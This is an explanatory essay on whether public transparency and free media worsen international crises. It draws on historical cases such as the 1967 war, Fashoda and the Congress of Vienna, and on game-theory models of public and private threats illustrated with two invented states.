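# Whether public transparency and free media make international crises worse

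## What transparency means in a crisis and why it was expected to help

Many scholars and officials expect openness to keep the peace, because states that can observe each other have less to fear and are less likely to misjudge each other. Others think openness does harm once a crisis has begun, because it spreads hostile statements, makes it harder for leaders to back down from their threats, and makes diplomatic messages harder to notice amid domestic argument.

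*The Concept of Transparency in International Relations* (McCarthy and Fluck, 2016) traces the hope that transparency would promote peace back at least to the eighteenth century. The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham thought public scrutiny could make Europe's foreign ministries less warlike, and Immanuel Kant held that a policy affecting other people's rights was wrong if it could not survive being made public. Woodrow Wilson promised to end secret diplomacy after the First World War. *'No appearance, always reality'* (Fluck, 2025) finds little use of the word "transparency" before the 1970s, but officials now use it routinely. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe treats military transparency between states as a source of peace, and Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, said in 2010 that unequal access to information was historically "one of the leading causes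 of interstate conflict".

### What becomes visible, to whom and when

Transparency is how easily outsiders can learn a state's capabilities, intentions and internal debates, whether or not the state chose to reveal them. Lindley (2006), in *Promoting Peace with Information*, sorts transparency by the source of the information. States agree to share some information through summits, inspections and buffer zones. They collect some by spying, and volunteer some to frighten or reassure a rival. Occasionally outsiders force a state to disclose information, as they did with Iraq after the Gulf War. The remaining sources, which Lindley calls "ambient", are news coverage, trade, travel, and the work of universities and campaign groups. Free media, meaning outlets that can publish, criticise and report dissent without government permission, are an ambient source. Lindley considers such sources hard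 for policymakers to manipulate, but warns that the press can spread errors and biases as well as facts.

The political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord chose to define transparency without regard to how anyone interprets the information, so a state can be very transparent and still be thoroughly misunderstood. McCarthy and Fluck object that this definition measures only the flow of information. Their objection has some force as a matter of language, but the narrower definition is useful because it leaves open whether more information produces better understanding, which is the point in dispute.

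Much of the disagreement about openness comes from people having different situations in mind. Three questions help to separate them.

Outsiders can count tanks in satellite images, but they have to infer a cabinet's intentions from what the government says and does. Domestic debate (speeches in parliament, editorials, opinion polls) contains evidence about what a government wants and what its voters will put up with, but the evidence is indirect and often contradictory.

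Information disclosed in a crisis may reach the rival government, the home public or everyone at once. McCarthy and Fluck point out that scholars use "transparency" both for a government's disclosures to a public and for the information that passes between states. The consequences can differ a good deal depending on who sees the information. If inspectors send a report only to two defence ministries, either ministry can correct a mistake privately, but if the report appears on a front page, both publics will form opinions about it the same day.

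The time available to check information depends on when it becomes visible. Analysts have months to check a figure against other sources in calm times, but during a crisis they may have a day, and their ministers may have an hour.

An argument about one kind of transparency may not hold for another. For example, evidence that satellite photographs stabilized relations between two rivals over twenty years of peace is weak evidence about how newspapers affect a crisis in the week of an ultimatum.

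### Two states and a border

Two invented countries, Arvia and Belmar, share a river valley. After a shooting at a customs post, Arvia moves three brigades to the frontier. Its cabinet wants only to protect the towns on its own side of the river. Belmar's generals see that the brigades could either guard those towns or cross the river within days, so they call up reserves. Arvia's generals take this as preparation for war.

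In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the standard treatment of the idea, and one of its examples is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet that size also threatened every state with a coast to raid, trade to cut off or colonies to isolate, whatever Britain intended. People can bar their windows without alarming the neighbours, but states often have no way to protect themselves that doesn't alarm other states.

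By this point Arvia and Belmar are in an international crisis, a confrontation in which the leaders see a real chance of war and have little time. The dataset *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2007) uses a slightly fuller definition, in which a state's highest decision-makers perceive a threat to basic values, a finite time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. Because both definitions depend on what leaders believe, a false report can help start a crisis if enough of them believe it, and a true one can help end it.

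Belmar most wants to know Arvia's resolve, meaning its willingness to fight rather than give way. Arvia tries to answer with signals, which are statements or actions meant to change what another party believes about the sender. It might pull its bridging equipment back from the river, since an army without bridges is poorly placed to invade. Lindley cites Mikhail Gorbachev's withdrawal of Soviet bridging equipment as a real example. But on the same evening a retired Arvian general demands the far bank on television, an opposition newspaper reports that conscripts are deserting, and a junior minister contradicts the foreign minister. Belmar's embassy reports all of this home along with the withdrawal. The general's demand, the newspaper report and the minister's remarks are noise, which is irrelevant, unauthorised or contradictory information that makes the signal hard to pick out.

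### The optimistic case

The case for openness begins with the cost of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both would be better off agreeing to a settlement beforehand. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and each would lose $20 by going to war. If both know that each has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), and any division that gives both more than $30 is better than fighting. But if each is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no division of $100 can give both that much.

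Suppose one state puts its chance of victory at *p* and the other puts its own at *r*. War is then worth 100*p* − 20 to one and 100*r* − 20 to the other. Both can accept a peaceful division only if those amounts total no more than 100, which means *p* + *r* ≤ 1.4. When the two sides agree about their relative strength, *p* + *r* equals 1 and the range of acceptable bargains is $40 wide, exactly the joint cost of the war. Mutual overconfidence shrinks that range and, if large enough, eliminates it. War is still possible when the states agree about strength, because one may misjudge how much its rival cares about the issue. It then has to guess how much it can demand, and Fearon shows that a rational leader will often accept some risk of war in the hope of a better deal.

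Openness should help at several points in this process, including by revealing peaceful intentions. If Belmar's diplomats can read Arvia's budget debates and talk to its opposition, and find nobody influential planning to take the far bank, they have less reason to assume the worst. Jervis illustrates the logic with the stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters will eat well if all of them keep their posts, but a man who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase one himself. All of them want the stag but lack confidence in each other, and information could provide that confidence.

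Openness can also correct mistaken estimates of a rival's strength. States that cannot see a rival's forces tend to assume, as a precaution, that those forces are large, and build to match. Lindley's example is the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when the United States vastly overestimated Soviet forces and the nuclear arms race worsened. The historian John Lewis Gaddis credits reconnaissance satellites with preventing a repeat. Underestimating the opposition is at least as dangerous. Germany in 1914 hoped that Britain would stay out, and India in 1962 was optimistic about Chinese intentions and capabilities until China attacked. Lindley quotes the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's sweeping conclusion that "anything that makes the world more transparent will reduce the risk of war".

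Fearon argues that governments don't simply tell each other the truth, even though ignorance is so harmful, because they gain by lying. If Belmar asked whether Arvia would fight for the valley, Arvia would say yes even if it were bluffing, so Belmar would learn nothing from the answer. German leaders in July 1914 could have asked London what it would do, but they would have had difficulty believing the reply. Fearon therefore claims that lack of information cannot explain war by itself, and that an explanation must include whatever stops states from disclosing what they know.

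Free media matter in a crisis because they carry information that the government did not choose to send. Schultz, in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, expects open party competition to have two effects. An opposition party that senses public unease about a war has a motive to say so, and a government that cannot hide such unease will bluff less often. When the opposition backs the threat instead, its support carries more weight abroad than the government's own word, because it could have objected. Quincy Wright, in his *Study of War*, had concluded, more gloomily, that public argument leaves democracies ill-equipped to use threats at all, because critics at home can always raise doubts about whether the government will act. Both think openness exposes weak threats, but they disagree about whether it makes the remaining threats more credible.

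Transparency also makes agreements easier to check. Suppose Arvia and Belmar are considering an agreement to withdraw twenty kilometres each. Either would be vulnerable if it withdrew and the other did not, so without inspection both may refuse to sign. With inspection, a side that cheats can expect to be discovered and to face a prompt response, so the only realistic outcomes are that both comply or neither does. Lindley adds that the prospect of monitoring can itself make states more willing to enter an agreement. What Fearon calls commitment problems limit this benefit. Even if inspectors establish that Arvia has complied this year, they cannot stop it from wanting to break the agreement in ten years, when it may be stronger.

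Lastly, openness is supposed to let citizens restrain their leaders. Kant reasoned that rulers who suffer nothing from a war will start one lightly, while the people who do suffer from it will hesitate if asked. This requires citizens to know what their government is doing. Baum and Potter, in *War and Democratic Constraint*, argue that elections alone are not enough. Citizens also need an independent opposition able to blow the whistle and media robust enough to make the information accessible in time.

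All of these arguments except perhaps the last treat war largely as a product of error or mistrust, and they work best for two states that are content with what they have and wrongly afraid of each other. But if Belmar wants the valley and has held back because it overrates Arvia's army, an accurate count of Arvian brigades would encourage it to attack. Lindley describes such cases as well as ones where transparency helps, and concludes that its effect depends heavily on who the parties are and what they believed beforehand. Lord, in *Fewer Secrets, Fewer Wars?*, similarly argues that some wars come from conflicting goals, and that seeing those goals more clearly may only make matters worse.

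### From openness to the democratic peace

The optimistic case for transparency gained much of its academic standing from the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight wars against each other. *Do Democratic Institutions Constrain or Inform?* (Schultz 1999) divides the explanations of this finding that are based on political institutions into two groups.

The older explanations for why democracies might avoid war descend from Kant. Voters can remove a leader who starts a damaging war, and dovish politicians with a share of power can block one, so democratic leaders have more to lose by fighting. The newer explanations grew out of the bargaining theory that Fearon and others developed. Democracies, on this account, may be just as willing to fight as other states, but other governments can tell more easily when their threats are serious. Some versions attribute this to the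 opposition, others to the political damage a leader suffers for abandoning a public threat. Eric Siegel's version emphasizes free media. A free press can inform foreigners about a state's military capabilities, its policy preferences and the extent of opposition at home. When these facts are readily available, dangerous uncertainty about them may never arise.

These accounts are easy to confuse because both predict peace between democracies, and countries with elections usually have a free press as well. Schultz noticed that they differ on what happens when a democracy threatens somebody. If voters hold democratic leaders back, the target should suspect that the threat is empty and resist, but if openness weeds out bluffs, the target should take the threat seriously and be more inclined to give way. The popular idea that openness brings peace therefore combines two claims that conflict in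 a crisis.

### Why openness might make a crisis worse

Critics of the optimistic case do not, for the most part, want a return to secrecy. Lord thinks transparency good for international politics on balance, and the argument that she and Finel make, which Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information* summarises, is aimed particularly at crises. They and Lindley examined historical cases to see whether openness helped or hurt. The pessimistic argument rests on three mechanisms:

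- Free media amplify hostile statements, giving threats and insults more prominence than conciliatory remarks, so that each government sees a more belligerent rival than the one its diplomats are dealing with.
- Domestic audiences who can follow the dispute press their leaders to stand firm, which leaves those leaders less room to make the concessions that would end it.
- Noise is easy to misread, and a government faced with a mass of contradictory reports can miss the real signal or find support for whatever it already believed.

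## Case studies of crises, congresses and peacekeeping

Optimists about openness expect a clear view of a rival's politics to calm governments in a crisis, while pessimists expect it to alarm them or make them reckless. One way to choose between these accounts is to examine what each government in past crises knew about the other and what it did with that knowledge, as Finel and Lord did in *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999).

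Finel and Lord studied seven crises. According to Wilson Quarterly, these ranged from the War of 1812 to the Sino-Soviet border dispute of 1969, and included the British-French confrontation at Fashoda in 1898, the First World War and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. They chose only crises in which neither side wanted war. This choice favors optimists about transparency, whose arguments are strongest when states wrongly fear each other.

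War still broke out in four of the seven cases. Finel and Lord concluded that transparency often made the crisis worse, though they found its effect unclear in the First World War. In one case, a lack of transparency appeared to let tensions ease. Their conclusion is weaker than the claim that openness causes war, since a crisis can get worse and still end peacefully, as the Fashoda crisis did, but it is still some evidence against Van Evera's sweeping claim.

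### Nasser and the Israeli press

In the 1967 crisis, an open state, Israel, faced a closed one, Egypt. In the second week of May the Soviet Union gave Syria, and apparently Egypt too, a false report that Israel was massing troops near the Syrian border. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, then sent large forces into the Sinai Peninsula, breaching the understanding that had kept it demilitarised since the Suez crisis of 1956. He also ordered out the UN troops between the two armies. According to INSS, an Israeli institute for security studies, he then closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, knowing that Israel would regard this as grounds for war. Israel attacked on 5 June.

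Nasser had plenty of information about Israel during these weeks. Some press reports emphasized the more belligerent remarks of Israeli leaders, while others emphasized how divided Israelis were about the right response. In passages quoted by Wilson Quarterly, Finel and Lord argue that the combination of the two did the harm. Nasser seemed overwhelmed by the noise of Israeli domestic politics, and presumed that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. With so many reports to choose from, he could "see whatever he wanted and confirm existing misperceptions about Israeli intentions".

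Both kinds of report were true, since Israeli leaders did make threats and Israelis did disagree. A more accurate press would not have helped Nasser much, because he had trouble deciding how much weight to give each report. Lord describes Saddam Hussein making the same mistake before the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam noticed that Congress and the American public gave only weak support to President Bush's threat to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, and he boasted that the United States had no "stomach" for a costly war. He was right that support was weak, but wrong to infer that the United States would not fight.

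Secrecy also contributed to the 1967 crisis. The Soviet report was a lie sent through a closed channel, and Egypt's own secrecy made mistakes easier. Israeli military intelligence had expected Egypt to avoid another war because it was already fighting in Yemen, and Egypt had no free press or open parliament against which to check that estimate. Both countries misjudged each other, and it isn't obvious whether Egypt's error about an open state or Israel's error about a closed one did more damage.

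Writers on the war also disagree about who provoked whom. The Wilson Center's *The 1967 Six Day War* describes Arab-inspired accounts in which Israel's provocative statements against the Syrian government drew Nasser in, and others that divide the blame among Arab states, Israel, the Soviet Union and the UN. All of them treat the crisis as a series of miscalculations. But if the Arab-inspired accounts are right, much of the harm came from threats that Israeli leaders made deliberately. A dictatorship can broadcast such threats as easily as a democracy can, so they are poor evidence that free media make crises worse.

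### Two readings of Fashoda

In September 1898 a British force moving up the Nile came upon a small French expedition at Fashoda, in what is now South Sudan. Both countries wanted control of the upper Nile valley, and both had elected parliaments and free newspapers, so each could follow the other's politics. Finel and Lord think this openness may have made misperception more likely. The newspapers "routinely reported unauthorized views", played up belligerent statements and played down conciliatory ones. A minister in Paris reading the London papers therefore had to guess which threats came from the government and which from people with no say in the matter. Lord adds that each side could also follow the other's parliamentary debates, and that this made the quarrel worse.

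Finel and Lord give two reasons the countries did not fight. The main policymakers on both sides managed to "insulate themselves from the pressures produced by transparency" and kept exchanging messages in secret, and France was willing to accept a humiliating defeat. According to Wilson Quarterly, Finel and Lord think that without transparency the crisis might never have occurred, or the two governments might have settled it sooner and with less bitterness.

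Schultz, in *Democracy and Coercive Diplomacy*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. Britain's Liberal opposition was free to attack the government's handling of the dispute, but its leaders supported the government. French ministers could see this unity and infer that the British threat was real and that waiting for British opinion to divide was pointless. France withdrew its expedition that November.

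The two readings are partly compatible, because Finel and Lord mostly explain how a quarrel over a remote fort became a war scare, while Schultz explains why France gave way. The same newspapers could have inflamed both publics and also convinced French ministers that Britain would not retreat. Schultz differs from Finel and Lord on what would have happened in private. Finel and Lord imagine a milder crisis, or none. On Schultz's reasoning, a secret Fashoda might have been more dangerous, since France would have had to guess whether Britain was bluffing and might have guessed wrong. A third explanation, which does not depend on newspapers, is that the Royal Navy was much stronger than the French fleet. Choosing among these explanations would require knowing what French ministers discussed when they decided to withdraw.

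Finel and Lord aired this disagreement the following year in a volume they edited, *Power and Conflict in the Age of Transparency*. It includes a chapter by Schultz on domestic competition and transparency in crises, subtitled "The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly".

Lord (2006), in *The Perils and Promise of Global Transparency*, extends the argument from crises between states to violence between groups, outside intervention and how governments rule. She grants that technology, the media and international organisations are loosening governments' control over information, but warns that some of the same forces spread hatred and lies. Her two main cases are the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and Singapore, where the government controlled information successfully even though the society was relatively open.

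Aftergood (2006) replied in *The Limits of Transparency*, a review of the book for the Federation of American Scientists, that the ill effects of too much transparency were "still a rather hypothetical problem", because governments were still restricting disclosure and some of those efforts were growing. This is a fair answer to a forecast about an age of openness, but it doesn't address the historical cases, since there was still plenty of secrecy in 1898, when newspapers did whatever harm they did. Lindley's review, *The Perils of Global Transparency* (2007), called the book "the single most pointed attack" on the usual view that transparency calms fears and prevents wars. Lindley had tested that view himself on a different set of cases.

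### A secret treaty in Vienna

In *Promoting Peace with Information*, Lindley asks whether the institutions through which states cooperate to prevent war, which he calls security regimes, supply information and whether that information helps. His earliest example is the Concert of Europe, the practice of great-power meetings that began at the Congress of Vienna in 1814. Until then, diplomats had dealt with crises two states at a time, so five states needed ten separate meetings for each to meet every other once.

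The Congress of Vienna almost broke down over Poland and Saxony. Russia had 200,000 troops in Poland at the end of the Napoleonic Wars and meant to keep the territory. Part of Poland had once belonged to Prussia, so Russia offered Prussia the kingdom of Saxony in exchange. Austria and Britain did not want Russian power to reach that far into central Europe, and Austria did not want a larger Prussia on its border. In October Tsar Alexander said of his troops in Poland, "Let them drive me out if they can!" On 30 December the Prussian negotiator, Prince Hardenberg, declared that refusing Prussia all of Saxony would be "tantamount to a declaration of war". By then the powers understood each other's positions very well, and talk of war was widespread in Vienna.

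On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret treaty in which each promised 150,000 men in case of attack. Tsar Alexander heard rumours of it, and the next day he asked the British foreign secretary, Viscount Castlereagh, whether they were true. Castlereagh's answer left him almost certain that they were. Alexander stopped backing Prussia's demand for the whole of Saxony, and Prussia, with no ally left, settled for two-fifths of it and some land on the Rhine. Russia kept most of Poland.

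Alexander gave way because he learned that he had more to fear than he had thought, and the crisis ended without anyone becoming less afraid. In Fearon's terms, the treaty lowered the odds of victory that Russia and Prussia could reasonably expect, which widened the range of settlements they would accept. Lindley concludes that transparency raised tensions while the powers were stating their positions, then helped to end the crisis by making a threat clear in time. He also credits the powers' reluctance to fight again so soon after a long war.

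He compared this crisis with the first partition of Poland in 1772 to judge how much the congress itself contributed. The partition involved similar powers, territory and dangers, but no common meeting. The powers again reached a three-way bargain, through letters and bilateral talks, but it took them about three years. Russia finally accepted the plan after learning that Turkey was sending silver to Austria under a supposedly secret alliance. That news went from the British ambassador in Constantinople to the French government, then to the king of Prussia, and then to Russia, whereas comparable news took a day to travel at the congress in Vienna.

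The Concert's next four crises gave weaker results. In *Avoiding Tragedy in Power Politics*, an article on the same material, Lindley finds that the Concert modestly increased transparency in four of the five crises, and that this helped bring two to a peaceful end and two to a peaceful standoff. When French troops lingered in Belgium in 1831, the other powers made clear that war might follow, and the French left. But much of that talking took place in Paris while the conference met in London, so the forum explains only part of the French withdrawal.

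Making positions clear did mild harm after the revolts in Spain and Naples in 1820. Austria, Prussia and Russia signed a declaration in favour of suppressing revolutions, which they had finished while Britain's representative was away. Britain refused to sign, which turned a known difference of opinion into an open breach. The Greek revolt of 1821 is even harder to reconcile with the view that openness helps in a crisis. Russia was close to war with Turkey on behalf of the Greeks, its fellow Orthodox Christians. The Austrian minister Metternich arranged for Tsar Alexander to receive many slanted and exaggerated reports about revolutionaries all over Europe, and Alexander decided against war. This misinformation helped to keep the peace, although Metternich spread most of it outside the Concert's meetings.

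Lindley looked in all five crises for evidence that transparency calms unwarranted fears, the benefit people most often expect from it. He found one piece of evidence, a remark by Castlereagh in 1816 that meeting together had prevented a "cloud of prejudice and uncertainty".

### Buffer zones and ballot pencils

UN peacekeepers gather information as part of their job, so their missions should suit the optimistic case better than a congress of rival monarchs does. The UN sent a force to Cyprus in 1964 to stop fighting between Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Its soldiers patrolled, investigated incidents and passed messages between the two sides. During a crisis in 1967 they refuted exaggerated rumours of atrocities, and Lindley finds that their accounts of who had done what sometimes deterred violence, because attackers could no longer credibly deny responsibility. Turkey still invaded in 1974,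 after supporters of union with Greece staged a coup on the island, and the peacekeepers' ability to correct local rumours had little bearing on that decision.

The invasion left a buffer zone about 180 kilometres long, which made violations easier to spot. The UN still dealt with more than 1,000 incidents a year through 2002. Building work often caused trouble because each side was allowed to repair its fortifications but not improve them, and the two can look much the same from across the line. In several incidents, the two sides were so suspicious of each other that a UN report might not have reassured anyone, whatever its contents. The Turkish side also trusted the mission less because the Greek and Greek Cypriot governments paid about half of its budget. Yet the UN could often use what it knew to make a troublemaker back down, so information in Cyprus, as in Vienna, was more useful for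 applying pressure than for reassurance.

On the Golan Heights, UN inspectors monitor limits on Israeli and Syrian forces. Lindley found the arrangements good on paper, but thought the staff, procedures and equipment were inadequate for such an elaborate agreement. Israel and Syria also already knew a lot about each other, so the inspectors had little to add. Secrecy had also helped somewhat in reaching the agreement. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state who mediated between the two governments after the 1973 war, limited what he told each about the other's position because he feared that their opening demands would make both walk away.

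The UN had more success in Cambodia, where people had much less information to begin with. It was preparing the country for an election in 1993, after more than twenty years of civil war and massacre. Some voters suspected the pencils for marking ballots contained radio beacons that would report their choices to a satellite, and others feared that secret electronic eyes would watch them at the polls. The UN answered with radio broadcasts, town meetings, singers and puppet shows, which explained that the ballot was secret and countered rumours of violence. Turnout was 90 per cent. In Namibia, where the UN ran a similar campaign, it was 96 per cent.

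It is hard to say how many of those voters would have stayed at home without the puppets, since people who have waited decades for an election may vote even if they distrust the pencils. The Cambodian rumours were also unusually easy to correct, because they were specific and false, and a single organisation had both the facts and the means to reach most of the country. A cabinet trying to judge whether its rival will fight has a harder question, which nobody can settle with a simple factual explanation.

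According to Lindley, regimes do best when the parties are poorly informed, not so prejudiced that new facts make no difference, and too weak to obstruct the UN. The UN also needs adequate resources and procedures. Governments in a serious crisis seldom meet these conditions. They have their own embassies and intelligence services, and are often strong enough to ignore the peacekeepers.

### How much the cases can prove

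Finel and Lord's rule for choosing cases depends on knowing what leaders wanted, and for 1967 this is disputed. Azure, an Israeli journal, describes a school of social scientists who hold that Israel's leaders went to war to distract the public from their failures at home. Nasser's wishes are also unclear, because he closed the straits knowing how Israel would react. If either government wanted war, the case breaks the rule, and Nasser's reading of the newspapers explains much less.

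The sample also includes only crises. If openness often resolves disputes before they become dangerous, a researcher who studies only crises will miss those successes and see mainly the failures.

Finel and Lord's study also lacks a comparison group. Four of their seven crises led to war, but that figure means little without knowing how often crises lead to war when neither side wants it and both governments are closed. If war followed one in three crises in which neither side wanted it, whether the governments were open or closed, a random sample of seven would still contain four or more wars about 17 per cent of the time. The study includes only one dispute between two secretive governments, those of China and the Soviet Union, which is too few for a comparison. The argument therefore has to rest on what Finel and Lord found inside each crisis, and so on their judgement about which reports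 influenced which leaders.

Lindley's crises from a more opaque age support different conclusions. The powers avoided a general war in 1772 without a forum, but Britain and France went to war in North America in the 1750s. They had different maps of the same land, which a joint commission failed to reconcile. In 1754 the governor of Massachusetts falsely reported to London that the French had begun to settle in his colony, and London had no quick way to check. News of the fighting at Fort Necessity took two months to arrive. Lindley argues that neither government wanted war when the clashes began, and that better information might have prevented it. If so, this is close to the case missing from Finel and Lord's study, an unwanted crisis that led to war when information was scarce.

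His method also has limits. He picked cases that were important, varied and well documented, but he admits he cannot tell whether they were easy or hard tests for transparency. He also graded the strength of the evidence himself, and many of the grades depend on guesses about what would have happened without a congress or a UN mission. The great powers did not go to war with each other in any of his five Concert crises, so those cases cannot show what happens when a congress fails badly.

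Every study of this kind also has trouble separating cause from effect. Lord points out that peace, or the desire for it, may produce transparency rather than the reverse. States that want to avoid fighting let inspectors in and attend conferences. An observer who finds inspectors and peace in the same place may be seeing two results of the same desire, and the inspectors may lose their access as soon as that desire fades.

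### Newspapers and inspectors

Lindley's results cannot refute Finel and Lord's, because he mostly studies a different kind of transparency. He does list them among the scholars who stress the harm that transparency can do, and he contrasts their kind of argument with the optimists'. But their definition, as quoted in Comor's (2002) review of their edited volume, covers information that becomes available "either to the public or other outsiders", which includes both newspaper editorials and inspectors' reports. Lindley largely leaves newspapers aside and concentrates on information that states have agreed to exchange or to let an institution collect.

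Castlereagh chose what Alexander would learn about the treaty, Alexander could question him in person, and neither had to worry about how the conversation would look in print. By contrast, no one controlled what Nasser learned about Israel, which came from politicians addressing their own voters and journalists looking for a story. The same governments may also want one kind of openness and avoid the other. Israel and Syria accepted UN inspection of their forces on the Golan, but Lord notes that Israeli and Palestinian negotiators often meet under a news blackout because publicity lets interest groups press them not to make concessions.

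The studies disagree on one point, which is whether more information can leave states knowing less. Lindley doubts that it can. He argues that even a flood of misinformation should make lies easier to catch, because diplomats at a conference can compare accounts and ask their allies what they have heard. He allows a possible exception for modern intelligence services, which have to pick signals out of a vast amount of telecommunications. If Finel and Lord are right about Nasser, he is a counterexample outside that exception, because newspapers and broadcasts alone were enough to get him into difficulty.

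Lindley's reasoning depends on having someone to ask, which may also explain why Nasser had such trouble. Egypt and Israel had no diplomatic relations in 1967, so Nasser had no Israeli ambassador to ask when the reports contradicted each other. Britain and France had embassies in each other's capitals in 1898, and their ministers communicated secretly while the press was hostile. A hostile press may therefore do the most damage where governments have no private way to correct it. This is a guess from two crises that differed in many other ways, including the strength of the two sides and the willingness of one of them to accept defeat.

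## Game-theory models of threats made in public and in private

During the Fashoda crisis, British and French ministers exchanged messages in secret while their newspapers quarrelled in public. Historians have trouble separating the effects of the two channels because both were in use at once. Game theorists avoid this problem by using hypothetical crises. They specify who moves when, what each player knows and how much each player values each outcome, and then work out what players who anticipate one another would do. Such a model can show which assumptions a conclusion about openness depends on, but it is not evidence that any real leader reasoned this way.

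### Why private talk is cheap

Suppose Arvia, the invented country from earlier, demands a customs post that Belmar holds on the bridge between the two countries. Arvia threatens war if Belmar refuses. The values below are illustrative and apply to both countries.

| Outcome for one side | Value to that side |
|---|---|
| The other side gives way | 10 |
| It gives way quietly | 0 |
| War | −20 |
| It gives way in public | −30 |

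An Arvian government with these values is bluffing, since it would rather drop its demand quietly (0) than fight (−20). But Arvia might have a resolute government, which would rather fight than drop the demand. Belmar can't tell which kind it faces.

Suppose Arvia makes a private threat, which its ambassador delivers without either country's public knowing. A bluffing government would send this message as readily as a resolute one, since it gains 10 if Belmar gives way and loses nothing if Belmar refuses. Game theorists call such a message "cheap talk".

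Belmar has to rely on what it already believed. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that Arvia is resolute. If Belmar resists, it gets 10 if Arvia is bluffing and −20 if Arvia is resolute, so the expected value of resisting is 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*. Giving way quietly is worth 0, so Belmar resists only if *q* is below one third. If it thinks the chance is one in five, it will resist, and if that estimate is right, war will follow one time in five.

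### How a public threat ties a leader's hands

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, argued that leaders can make their threats believable by issuing them in public. A leader who then backs down suffers political damage at home, called an audience cost. In the example this cost is 30. Once Arvia's prime minister has promised on television to take the customs post, retreat is worth −30 and war −20, so even a government that was bluffing will fight if Belmar refuses, although it values the customs post no more than before.

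If Belmar's leaders can still give way without political damage, perhaps because their censors keep the story out of the papers, the threat succeeds. They know that refusal means war, so they hand over the post without a fight.

Belmar can also learn about Arvia's original intentions from a public threat, because bluffing in public is risky. Let *s* be Arvia's estimate of the chance that Belmar will give way. Arvia's expected payoff from a public bluff is then 10*s* − 20(1 − *s*), which is positive only when *s* is above two thirds. A resolute government would make the threat whatever the value of *s*. So if Arvia threatens publicly when it has little reason to expect Belmar to give way, Belmar can infer that Arvia is probably resolute. Smaller audience costs make bluffing worthwhile at lower values of *s*. If the cost of a public retreat were only 5, a bluff would have a positive expected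 payoff whenever *s* was above one third.

Fearon's own model, which he calls a political "war of attrition", is longer than this. Özyurt (2014) describes its moves in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*. Two states dispute a prize, and at every moment each can escalate, quit or attack. If either attacks, both receive their payoffs from war. If one quits, the other takes the prize, and the quitter incurs an audience cost that has been growing since the crisis began. Each leader knows their own side's cost of war but can only guess the rival's.

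Suppose the audience cost grows by 3 a day in both countries. On the first day, either leader can retreat with little penalty. Late on the seventh day the cost passes 20, after which retreat is worse than war. Leaders who would rather settle have reason to do so early, so the longer a rival holds out, the more likely it is to be resolute. Fearon concludes that audience costs let leaders learn what an adversary really wants. But the same costs that make holding out a believable sign of resolve also rise until neither side will retreat.

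In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience, such as a democracy facing a dictatorship, is always less likely to back down. Military strength and national interests that everyone can observe have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, presumably because leaders took them into account before starting it. The simplest version of the model, in which each leader knows that the other would rather settle than fight, shows why a strong audience helps. Suppose the audience cost grows by 3 a day in Arvia and by 1 a day in Belmar. Belmar knows that Arvia will never quit after the seventh day and only needs to hold on until then. Belmar would gain nothing by waiting, so it gives way at once. Fearon suggested that democracies could therefore signal their intentions more clearly than authoritarian states, and that this might ease the security dilemma between democracies.

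The result is much worse when both publics are watching and can punish a retreat. Arvia makes its demand on television, and Belmar's newspapers carry it the same evening. Giving way in public is now worth −30 to Belmar and war is worth −20, so Belmar refuses. Arvia faces the same values, so it attacks. Each side gets −20 from a war that neither wanted, though either could have given way quietly for 0.

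An Arvian cabinet that foresaw this would make its demand in private, so the trap requires a misjudgement or an accident. Arvia might underestimate how angry Belmar's voters would be, or a reporter might publish a threat that the ambassador meant to deliver in private. Free media make that kind of accident more likely. Surveys are needed to measure the penalty for backing down. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), estimate that it can be large enough for a US president to prefer fighting a war that he or she will not win.

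### Letting the target give way unseen

Governments constantly rely on private diplomacy, even though Fearon's argument seems to leave little use for it. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) explains why with a model in which both the state making the threat and the state receiving it have a domestic audience. In this model, a private threat of limited credibility can be just as compelling as a fully credible public one.

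In the customs post example, suppose Belmar thinks there is an even chance that Arvia is resolute. Resisting a private threat is then worth 10 − 15, or −5, to Belmar, and giving way quietly is worth 0, so Belmar gives way. Arvia's threat was only half believable, but it achieved as much as a certain threat could have. A public threat would have been completely believable but would have failed, because Belmar would rather fight than give way in front of its own voters.

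Let *a* be the political damage Belmar's leaders suffer if they give way in public. They will resist if 10 − 30*q* is greater than −*a*, or equivalently if *q* is below (10 + *a*)/30. If *a* is 0, Arvia needs to seem at least one-third likely to fight. If *a* is 5, it needs to seem at least half likely, and if *a* is above 20, Belmar will resist even if it is certain that Arvia will fight. Going public makes Arvia's threat more credible, but it also raises how likely Arvia must seem to fight before Belmar gives way.

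Kurizaki allows that a public threat is sometimes better. If Belmar puts the chance that Arvia is resolute at one in five, it will resist a private threat, and sometimes the result will be war. A public threat would avoid that war if Belmar's leaders lost only 5 by giving way, since they would accept that loss to escape a certain fight. Private threats work best when the target already has some reason to worry and would suffer badly at home for giving way. Kurizaki illustrates this with the Alaska boundary dispute, in which the United States pressed Britain over the border between Alaska and Canada.

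Other theorists doubt that private threats carry as little risk as the basic model assumes. Robert Trager, in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), points out that a threat can damage the whole relationship between two states, whether or not the public hears of it. Suppose that Belmar would respond to any threat by cancelling a shared dam, a loss of 4 for Arvia. A bluffing Arvia would then threaten only if it thought the chance of success was above 40 per cent. In *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, Trager also describes Anne Sartori's argument that governments avoid empty threats so that rivals will believe them next time. If either argument is right, governments can learn something from each other in private, and publicity is less necessary than Fearon's model suggests.

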